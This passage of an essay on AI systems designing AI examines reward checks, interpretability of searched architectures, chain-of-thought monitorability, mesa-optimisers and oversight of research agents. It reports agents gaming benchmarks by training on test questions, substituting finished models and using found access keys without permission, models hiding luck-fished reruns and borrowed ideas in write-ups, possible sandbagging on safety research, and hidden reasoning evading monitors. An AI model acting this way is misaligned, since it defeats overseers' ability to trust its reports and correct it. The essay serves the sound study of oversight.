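In mathematics and programming, a program can compute the reward by comparing the final answer with the correct one or running the code on a set of tests. Mahmoud and colleagues call such rewards highly effective. These rewards are also easy to read, but they cover only what the program checks, so code that works only on the tested inputs would earn the full reward. Mahmoud and colleagues also cite experiments by Shao and colleagues in which models improved substantially even with spurious rewards, so better results after training are weak evidence that the reward was right.

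### Inspecting a reward that nobody can read

A reward model lets a designer pursue goals that no one can write down, but people can't tell what it rewards by reading its weights. When the reward is a formula or code, they often can. The backflip formula plainly gives more reward for rotating at a greater height, and reading Eureka's code was enough to find the penalty that had the opposite of its intended effect. A rubric restores some of this, because people can read its items, but they can't see from them how the grader will apply them.

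Researchers test reward models with examples chosen to expose particular faults. Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in summaries, and their larger reward model preferred the correct version 97.2% of the time. They also had labellers make small improvements to summaries. The model preferred the improved version 82.8% of the time, almost as often as other people did (84.1%). However, it was biased towards longer summaries. When the improvement made the summary shorter, the model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

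Public benchmarks test whether a reward model scores the better answer higher, but this predicts the outcome of training poorly. For nine reward models listed in *RewardBench 2* (2025), benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. These scores had a correlation of 0.71 with results from best-of-*n* sampling but −0.26 with results from reinforcement learning. The nine policies trained by reinforcement learning scored within 1.3 points of each other, so there was little difference for any benchmark to predict. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports a rank correlation of only 0.37 with results after reinforcement learning, and the two other benchmarks it was compared with did worse.

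Some AI judges explain their verdicts, so people can check their reasons too. In *R-Align* (2026), the judges' accuracy on one benchmark correlated at 0.37 with the quality of the trained policies. A score that also required sound reasons correlated at 0.95. Part of the difference arises because the judges' accuracies were so similar, all between 73% and 76%.

Developers also need to know when to stop training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the weak grader's reward kept rising until training ended, long after the checkers' scores had peaked. The researchers found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and they measure how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks while the policy is learning what the rubric requires. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within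 100 training steps of the checkers' highest score.

Even a crude error can go unnoticed without such monitoring. A programming mistake in the 2019 experiments reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty for straying from the original model. The labellers were instructed to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, in fluent English. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggested giving every labeller a way to halt the process, like the cord that lets Toyota's workers stop the assembly line.

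## Are machine-made designs harder to understand?

Nobody can read a reward model's purpose from its weights, but people have usually at least chosen the network's layout. When a search chooses the layout, people may lose even that much understanding. Human designers pick parts partly because they can reason about what those parts will do, while a search picks whatever scores highest, whether or not anyone can understand it. The resulting designs may therefore be irregular, work for reasons nobody can explain, and change faster than researchers can adapt their tools for looking inside networks. The weakest part of this argument is that it overstates how well human designers understand their own networks.

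### How well people understand their own designs

The reasons people give for the parts they invent are a poor guide to what works. Narang and colleagues found that most proposed improvements to the Transformer did not help, although each presumably had a plausible rationale. Even RegNet's rule that width should grow linearly with depth came from observing which networks did well. The rule is easy to apply, but it does not explain why linear growth works.

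Knowing the layout is also only a small part of understanding a trained network. A diagram of a Transformer fits on one page, but the model's behaviour depends on billions of weights set during training. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that research on the inner workings of networks would need further breakthroughs to produce reliable tools for overseeing language-model agents. Nearly all the leading models at the time were Transformers, which people had designed.

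The claim that searches select only for their score is better supported. The searches for NASNet, Puzzle, LFM2 and CFDN rewarded some mix of accuracy, loss, speed and memory use. In ASI-ARCH, a language model also graded the elegance of the code, but its grade does not show that people can predict what the network will do.

Automated searches do not always select complicated designs. Puzzle produced layers of very different sizes, but LFM2's search selected short convolutions with a few attention layers. How easy a design is to understand also depends heavily on the form in which the search returns it and on whether anyone simplifies it afterwards. For example, Lion consists of short formulas, whereas VeLO is a neural network.

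### Tools made for Transformers

Searches increasingly select layers other than ordinary attention, but most tools for studying language models were made for Transformers. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) explains why other layers are harder to study. Attention computes an explicit weight for every pair of tokens, so a researcher can see which earlier words the model used. Mamba and other state-space models instead blend the earlier text into a hidden state, so there are no such weights to inspect.

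Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three existing tools on Mamba and on RWKV, another design with a memory of fixed size. One tool, contrastive activation addition, changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal values while it runs. Researchers give the model many pairs of prompts, one ending in an answer that shows a behaviour *z* and one in an answer that does not. For layer *ℓ*, the vector is the difference between the average internal values *h* in the two cases:

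$$v_\ell = \mathbb{E}\,[h_\ell \mid z] - \mathbb{E}\,[h_\ell \mid \neg z]$$

Adding *v* should make the behaviour more likely, and subtracting it should make it less likely. In Mamba, this changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15. In BTLM, a Transformer of similar size trained on the same text, the largest change was 0.2. The probability of flattery barely changed in either model. Paulo and colleagues also added vectors directly to the fixed-size memory, which an ordinary Transformer does not have. With a vector made from the instructions "Use French" and "Write in English", RWKV responded in French to an English request for a story about dogs.

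The tuned lens converts the values at each layer into a prediction of the next word. These predictions improved steadily from layer to layer in Mamba and RWKV, as in Transformers.

For the third test, Paulo and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and wrongly when "Bob" did. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal values as input, on easy questions with "Alice". On hard questions with "Bob", most probes detected the correct answer, with an AUC above 0.7, even though the model gave a wrong one.

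These tools transfer because they require little of the architecture. The tuned lens, for example, requires only that each layer add its output to a running total, and it fits a separate conversion for every layer. It should therefore work on a model with uneven layers, such as Puzzle's. The experiments did not test this, because Mamba and RWKV each repeat one kind of layer.

More detailed explanations are harder to get. According to *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), few studies have examined in depth how to explain Mamba's outputs. One approach rewrites a Mamba layer as an implicit form of attention, so that researchers can apply Transformer methods to it. But Mamba's gates and some of its other components cause theoretical problems for methods that trace an output back to its inputs, so these components need special rules. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation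 Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) mentions another approach, which treats parts of Mamba like the input and forget gates of the LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997.

Hybrid models, which both Puzzle and AIRA have produced, can mislead someone who uses only familiar tools such as attention weights. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that in models mixing linear and ordinary attention, the ordinary attention retrieves information, but the linear attention helps build the query. The attention weights would show where such a model retrieved information from, but not how it formed the query.

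Another complication is that more than one explanation can pass the same causal test. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) reports this for one behaviour of Mamba-2. The result does not show that Mamba-2 is worse than a Transformer in this respect, since any large network may have parts that can replace each other.

People designed Mamba and RWKV, so tools for them are scarce because the layers are new, not because of automation. Automation would make the shortage worse if it brought new layers into use faster. Mamba appeared in 2023 and Paulo and colleagues published their tests in April 2024, but researchers were still working out the finer methods in 2026. Of the 1,773 designs that ASI-ARCH trained, only those that people actually use would need tools. But if every new model used newly invented layers, a two-year delay would mean that the detailed tools always arrived too late.

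### Reasoning that never becomes text

At present, the easiest way to follow a language model's reasoning is to read its chain of thought, the text it writes before it answers. Korbak and colleagues argue that Transformers need this text for hard problems. While a Transformer processes one token, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. To continue a long calculation, the model therefore has to write a token at the top layer and read it back in at the bottom.

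Suppose a calculation has 200 steps that must happen in order, and each layer can perform one. A model with 48 layers needs five passes, and it can only carry intermediate results across the four gaps between them through the text it writes. People reading that text may still miss something important. Korbak and colleagues warn that the visible reasoning may look harmless while other reasoning stays hidden, and that a model could use words in ways people cannot decode. But in practice, models have often written in plain English that they intended to cheat.

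A search for efficiency could remove the need for a written chain of thought. Each written token takes a full pass through the model but, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, carries at most about 17 bits of information. A hidden vector of 4,000 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, has room for 64,000 bits, although a model would not use all of it. A search that measures only accuracy, speed and memory would count a shorter chain of thought as an improvement, with no penalty for the lost readability.

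Looped models are one way to do more of the reasoning in hidden vectors. They send these vectors through the same layers several times before producing a token. If *L*<sub>loop</sub> layers run *T* times and *L*<sub>fixed</sub> layers run once, the effective depth is

$$L_{\text{eff}} = L_{\text{fixed}} + T\,L_{\text{loop}}$$

Running all 48 layers in the example four times gives a depth of 192 without adding weights. The 200-step calculation then needs only one written handover, and with eight loops it needs none. The linear attention layers from ASI-ARCH and CFDN do not have this effect by themselves. Their memory also carries hidden information from token to token, but each layer's memory feeds back into that same layer, not from the top of the network to the bottom.

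OpenAI used looping, also called recurrent depth, for part of GPT-6 Astra. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the technique saves computing power and that several safety experts objected to it. Some worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that after OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, their chains of thought were one of the few ways to work out what had happened. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that monitoring might get harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes", and the company's researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Kahn does not attribute the design to an automated search, but the case shows that pressure for efficiency can lead to hidden reasoning. An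 automated search would apply the same pressure without anyone weighing the objections.

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, measured the effect of looping on Ouro, a family of small open models whose number of loops users can change. In five of their eight tasks, the prompt included the right answer as the user's guess. A second model then checked whether Ouro's chain of thought admitted to relying on the guess. Since Ouro would have solved some questions anyway, the score allows for this:

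$$\text{score} = \min\!\left(\frac{P(\text{admits} \mid \text{hint, correct})}{R},\; 1\right), \qquad R = \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{hint}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no hint})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{hint})}$$

If a model is right 80% of the time with the hint and 40% without it, at least half of its correct answers depend on the hint, so *R* is 0.5. If it admits using the hint in 30% of its correct answers, it scores 0.6.

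When the prompt also told the smaller Ouro model to hide what had decided its answer, going from four loops to eight lowered its score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. The other five tasks showed no consistent decline. Neither the change in accuracy nor the length of the text explained the drops. The extra loops may have made the model better at hiding its reasons, as instructed, without reducing its need for the text. Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no evidence that the looped ones were generally harder to monitor, though the models also differed in training.

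The score that a search uses may matter as much as the layers it selects. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) found that models reason better without visible text when their base model has a lower perplexity, and that some architectural changes had the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a forum post that collects similar evidence, concludes that the relationship is consistent. Many architecture searches aim to lower perplexity or the closely related loss, so a successful search could make reasoning less visible even if it never proposed a loop. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026), which draws on the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release model tests, reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

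### Goals that nobody chose

Hidden reasoning would matter more if a network used it to pursue goals of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) describes how this could happen. Training searches for weights that lower the loss, so the paper calls it the base optimiser. The trained network usually just computes an answer, but it could also run its own search, comparing possible actions by an internal objective. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimiser.

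A trained system may pursue an objective that matches the reward only during training. Suppose a warehouse robot earns points for collecting urgent parcels, and in training every urgent parcel has a red label. The robot might learn to plan routes to red objects. It would earn every available point until the warehouse changed its labels, and would then plan equally good routes to the wrong objects.

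The paper examines when training will produce a mesa-optimiser and what its objective will be. Architecture affects whether one emerges. A network can run an internal search only if it has the capacity to represent one, and a memory for intermediate results makes this easier. Architecture search adds an outer loop around training. If networks that search internally get better scores, this loop will favour architectures that tend to produce them, even though nobody specified this property.

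This argument is theoretical, and the searches from NASNet to CFDN did not test it. They measured how well networks performed, and a robot that seeks urgent parcels performs the same as one that seeks red objects as long as the urgent parcels are the only red objects. A proper test would train different architectures on the same task, look inside each for a search process and identify its objective. For large models, this would need better tools than researchers have. According to the paper, image classifiers do not generally perform optimisation themselves, so the argument has little bearing on NASNet or EfficientNet. It is more relevant to agents that plan, and to looped models, whose extra depth leaves more room for a hidden search.

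### Searching for readable networks

A search neglects readability only if nobody includes it in the score. Carmichael, Moon and Jacobs (2021), in *Learning Interpretable Models Through Multi-Objective NAS*, did include it. Their evolutionary search, XNAS, covered 15,625 small image classifiers and looked for the best trade-offs between accuracy and a measure they called introspectability:

$$I = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{c<k} D\big(\bar{\Phi}_c, \bar{\Phi}_k\big)$$

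*N* is the number of classes, and Φ̄<sub>*c*</sub> lists the average output of every unit in the network for images of class *c*. *D* is the cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. A high score means the network's responses differ greatly between classes, such as cats and lorries.

| Dataset | Search for | Best accuracy | Median accuracy | Best introspectability | Median introspectability |
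|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | Accuracy | 99.1% | 98.8% | 0.353 | 0.255 |
| MNIST | Both | 99.1% | 98.6% | 0.390 | 0.258 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 87.7% | 84.3% | 0.328 | 0.077 |
| CIFAR-10 | Both | 87.9% | 74.6% | 0.552 | 0.196 |
| ImageNet-16-120 | Accuracy | 47.8% | 44.9% | 0.301 | 0.053 |
| ImageNet-16-120 | Both | 47.3% | 39.1% | 0.317 | 0.104 |

The best accuracy hardly changed, but the most accurate network and the most introspectable one may not be the same. The trade-off is clearer in the medians, where introspectability on CIFAR-10 more than doubled and accuracy fell by almost 10 points. Carmichael and colleagues found that the trade-off was steeper on harder tasks, and that some highly introspectable networks did no better than guessing. Including the measure in the training loss as well raised the best CIFAR-10 introspectability score to 0.654 and lowered the best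 accuracy by only 0.2 points, but it slowed training by several orders of magnitude.

Separating the classes was useful for finding wrong labels. When Carmichael and colleagues mislabelled a fifth of the training images, a network with high introspectability detected these at a rate about 20% higher than one with low introspectability. But this is a narrow kind of understanding, because a network may separate cats from lorries by their backgrounds and still score well.

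The measure is also easy to inflate, as Carmichael and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a network has two units, with average outputs of (3, 1) for cats and (1, 3) for lorries. The cosine distance is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. Adding two units whose outputs don't affect its predictions changes the averages to (3, 1, 4, 0) and (1, 3, 0, 4), which raises the distance to 1 − 6/26 = 0.77. XNAS could not inflate the measure this way because its search space had no such parts. An agent that writes its own code could add them, so a readability score for agents would need checks against metric exploitation.

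### When the designer writes down its reasons

Unlike earlier searches, agents such as those in ASI-ARCH and CFDN give a written reason for each change. That reason could be wrong about why the agent made the change or why the change works.

Korbak and colleagues point out that written reasoning is an incomplete record of how a model reaches a decision. In some of Wang and colleagues' examples, Ouro either used the hint only to check an answer it presented as its own or did not mention the hint. A design agent could similarly take an idea from a summary of a human paper and present it as its own. Researchers could test for this in the same way, by removing the summary and seeing whether the agent still proposed the idea.

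To find out why a change works, researchers have to remove or reverse it and retrain the network with several random seeds. The agent that reversed the order of CFDN's two corrections had a clear reason, but the evidence for it is only as reliable as the two versions' scores, which depended heavily on a misleading retrieval proxy. An explanation can also misdescribe the code, as with Eureka's backwards penalty. Even if an agent's note describes a new attention layer correctly, the layer may improve the model for a reason other than the one given.

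## Checking the work when AI systems do the designing

Testing an agent's explanation of a new layer it designed takes time, and AI systems now produce changes much faster than people can examine them. Companies therefore rely more on scores and on other AI systems to decide which results to trust. Automated research leaves better records than human research usually does, so it could be easier to check, provided someone examines those records.

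### How much of the work AI does

AI generated 25% of new code at Google in October 2024, half by autumn 2025 and 75% in 2026, and human developers reviewed it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. The Chinese news site Huxiu reports in *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) that AI made 91.3% of code changes at Google DeepMind by September 2026. But only 11.9% of merge requests, the packages of changes programmers submit to the main code, were fully autonomous, meaning that they took fewer than three rounds of human instruction. In the other 88.1%, people still set the direction, corrected the AI repeatedly or rewrote central parts. These figures measure how often people stepped in rather than how carefully they read the code, so a change that took three one-line instructions counts as needing a person.

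Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that Huxiu cites, explains how AI can write most of the code without speeding up the whole by much:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Here *p* is the share of time spent on work AI can accelerate, and *s* is how many times faster that work becomes. Suppose a project takes five weeks of programming, three weeks of waiting for training runs and two weeks of checking. If AI makes the programming ten times as fast, the project takes 5.5 weeks instead of 10, a speed-up of only 1.8. Faster design also makes it more tempting to check less, because checking now takes more than a third of the time, up from a fifth, and halving it would save another week.

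In November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, lists designing architectures and tuning settings among the jobs AI now helps with. Kavukcuoglu also credited the process with a faster release schedule, though he did not claim that it runs without people. His claim about the schedule is hard to reconcile with the October finding, unless the two statements are based on different measures.

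METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, found a clearer acceleration at Anthropic. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises its 11-week assessment, which drew on internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. But the estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, whereas Huxiu's article predicts limits from computing power, diminishing returns and the difficulty of verifying results.

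Quoc Le, who co-wrote the 2016 paper that began modern architecture search, has since founded Discovery Loop with Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat and Oriol Vinyals to automate research as a whole. The company plans to have AI systems propose experiments, run thousands of them at once and learn from the results. It will start with machine learning and use what it finds to improve its own technology. It has published its plans but no results so far. It expects its approach to work for any problem "with measurable outcomes". Zoph and Le's first search also needed a measurable outcome, because its controller could learn only from an accuracy score.

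### More experiments than anyone can read

One person would need about five months of full-time work to spend half an hour reading each of ASI-ARCH's 1,773 trials. At Discovery Loop's intended scale, people could read only a small sample. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, names validation as the biggest question that AI-generated ideas raise for science funders and policymakers. In practice, people use a metric to choose which results to look at, so an agent that finds a way around the metric can also evade human review.

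*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) documented agents doing this. Each agent received a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and a benchmark on which to improve it. The agent had internet access and ten hours on one GPU, and could choose its own data and methods. Pairing four base models with seven benchmarks gave 28 tasks. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the developers' own trained versions. Showing the base models a few worked examples in the prompt gave 18.1%, and the agent's entire lead over that figure came from one benchmark, which tests whether a model can write correct requests to software tools. But the best scores more than doubled in about half a year, so newer agents probably do better.

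Some agents trained on the test questions. Others submitted a developer's finished model instead of training their own, or used access keys they had found to generate data without permission. The rules forbade training on the test questions and substituting another model. A language model checked for violations, and any run it flagged received the untrained model's score.

Explicit rules seem to prevent much cheating, though each rule helps only against a cheat that someone has anticipated. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes a trial that removed the four rules against specific cheats from PostTrainBench's instructions. The agents then cheated in four of five cases and scored far higher than in the original runs, with less training time. The trial was small and the runs differed in length, so the exact rate means little. The agents probably read the shorter instructions as permission to get a high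 score by any means.

The training that makes agents good at research may also make them more likely to exploit weaknesses in how their work is scored. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on the same tasks. R1-Zero, which had gone through reinforcement learning, exploited such weaknesses much more often.

An agent can also inflate its results without breaking any explicit rule. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI, in which two models had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's improvement on a generous reading, but 15% after Epoch allowed for slower training and excluded illegitimate gains. Claude Fable 5 achieved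 none of the improvement.

Both models had repeated almost identical training runs and kept the luckiest. The best of ten runs of a useless technique would score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, through the same kind of luck that produces lucky winners in an architecture search. The transcripts show that both models knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the network). Its final write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also made borrowed ideas look new. Owen and Bye concluded that a person would have to check every result, which removes much of the benefit of automation.

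### AI systems as judges

One way to check the results is to have another AI system read them. ASI-ARCH used a language model to grade the elegance and novelty of its designs. PostTrainBench uses one language model to detect cheating and another to grade creative writing and medical answers, so on those two benchmarks an AI system judges a model that an AI agent trained.

A judge might also favour work that resembles its own, which would be particularly harmful when comparing machine-made designs with human ones. If the same model proposed an architecture and graded it, the machine's design could start with an advantage unrelated to quality, even if the comparison were otherwise matched. The risk applies to judgements that a program cannot measure, such as whether an idea is new or an explanation is sound, but not to measured accuracy or speed.

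Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges misses a fifth of all faults. If their errors are independent, a fault gets past all three with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. If the judges are copies of one model and always miss the same faults, the probability is still 20%. Models from different companies would probably fall between these figures, since they are trained on much of the same text.

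### An agent that holds back

Metric exploitation makes a result look better than it is, and a fresh test can expose it. An agent that does poor work on purpose is harder to catch, because most experiments fail anyway. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI #194* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks, which may be an example of this. If an agent openly refused a task, people would at least know it had not done the work.

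Suppose an agent completes 16% of the items in a set of coding tasks, but only 10% when the same work is described as safety research. Nobody could notice this difference by reading a few results. An 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level would take about 490 independent items under each description. A laboratory also has to suspect the problem before it prepares two versions of the same task. If an agent held back on safety research such as a search for networks that are easier to monitor, the laboratory might wrongly conclude that no such network performs well.

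### What the records make possible

Human research is often hard to check too, as Li and Talwalkar found when they examined published architecture searches. People also rerun experiments until one works, and seldom record that they did. Owen and Bye could identify the agents' lucky reruns because the transcripts recorded both the runs and the reasons for them.

An automated system can store the code, random seed and score of every trial, including the failures, and apply the same tests each time. Software could then search the records for nearly identical runs and flag a winner that was the best of 20 attempts. Repeating the work is also comparatively cheap. According to Rank and colleagues, repeating all 28 tasks with the best agent cost at most about $1,600 in model fees and GPU time. They ran the leading agents three times each, and few human research teams could repeat a whole project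 that many times.

The records sometimes also contain evidence of care. In one run that Rank and colleagues published, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a filter to keep more than 70 known test problems out of its training data. A reader can check such a filter directly. A model's stated reasons are less reliable than its code, because they may not be its real ones, and the trend towards hidden reasoning would make the stated reasons less useful.

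### Sealed tests, repeats and human approval

A test set that agents cannot see removes the benefit of lucky reruns, since luck on one set of questions does not carry over to another. But the agents must have no practical way to get the questions. PostTrainBench took its questions from public benchmarks and gave agents internet access, so its organisers had to rely on rules and a judge. A hidden test also becomes less reliable if agents see their score after every attempt, because they can then select for luck on those questions too. Limiting the number of attempts is therefore as important as hiding the answers.

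Even a sealed test is misleading if it measures the wrong thing. CFDN's retrieval gain, for example, mostly disappeared when the model had to write whole answers, and testing it on new questions in the old format would not have shown this. A sealed test should therefore use the real task, even if the search had to use a proxy.

Independent replication catches more problems, including coding errors and unfair training recipes. It works best for small models, which many university groups can afford to retrain. Hardly anyone outside a few companies has the computing power to replicate a frontier model, and the developer may not release the code. Within a company, checking a random sample of trials is a cheaper alternative. If people examine 300 randomly chosen results and find no faults, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the results have faults they would recognise. A sample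 of 300 is enough whether the search ran 10,000 trials or a million, and checking it at half an hour per result would take one person about a month. The sample must include failed trials, or the check will miss agents that deliberately underperform.

People cannot approve thousands of candidates, but they can approve the few decisions that shape all the others, such as the reward, the fitness metric and the architecture a company intends to use in its next large model. The Gran Turismo experiments suggest that this oversight is worthwhile, because agents kept to the driving limits far more reliably when a person commented during the search. But that person watched the agents drive. Someone who only reads the reward's code would at best catch a backwards penalty, and would have little chance of predicting how an agent might exploit the rest of the reward. Reviewers of an architecture should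 also check whether it lets the model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which an efficiency search does not measure.

### What outsiders can find out

Companies do most of these checks internally, if at all. In *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) observe that AI is already integral to research at leading companies, and that experts disagree about whether full automation will follow. Better public figures would help settle the question, but Anthropic's reports show how much the usefulness of such figures depends on their wording and on what the company keeps private.

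METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) particularly criticised the sample size and question framing of a staff survey. The company's public August report put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just under two, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public report's wording was accurate, but "about two" would have been more informative.

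The difference matters because Anthropic's policy treats progress as dramatically accelerated when it runs at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much and automation is a plausible cause, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed this line. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had crossed an early warning threshold.

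Outsiders cannot check these judgements. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which ones depended on the missing material. This arrangement is better than an unsupported company statement, but it requires the public to trust the assessor. It could also work for architectures and rewards, which companies likewise have commercial reasons to keep secret.

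Anthropic also wrote in its S-1, which companies file in the United States before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Securities law requires companies to disclose important risks there to protect investors, but it does not require them to publish their measurements or let outsiders test their models.

A useful public report would need more than the share of code that AI writes. Google DeepMind's 91.3% and 11.9% describe the same work but give opposite impressions. Publishing how many results people examined, how they chose them and how many turned out to be wrong would be more informative. Measurements of the models' own ability to do research are also getting less reliable, as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns.

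In an essay of 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law to give people more time by imposing a cooling-off period of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a breakthrough model, Huxiu reports. During that period, the company could not use the model to develop the next one. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks, so a review of similar depth would fit within a 90-day pause, but only if the assessors could start almost at once.
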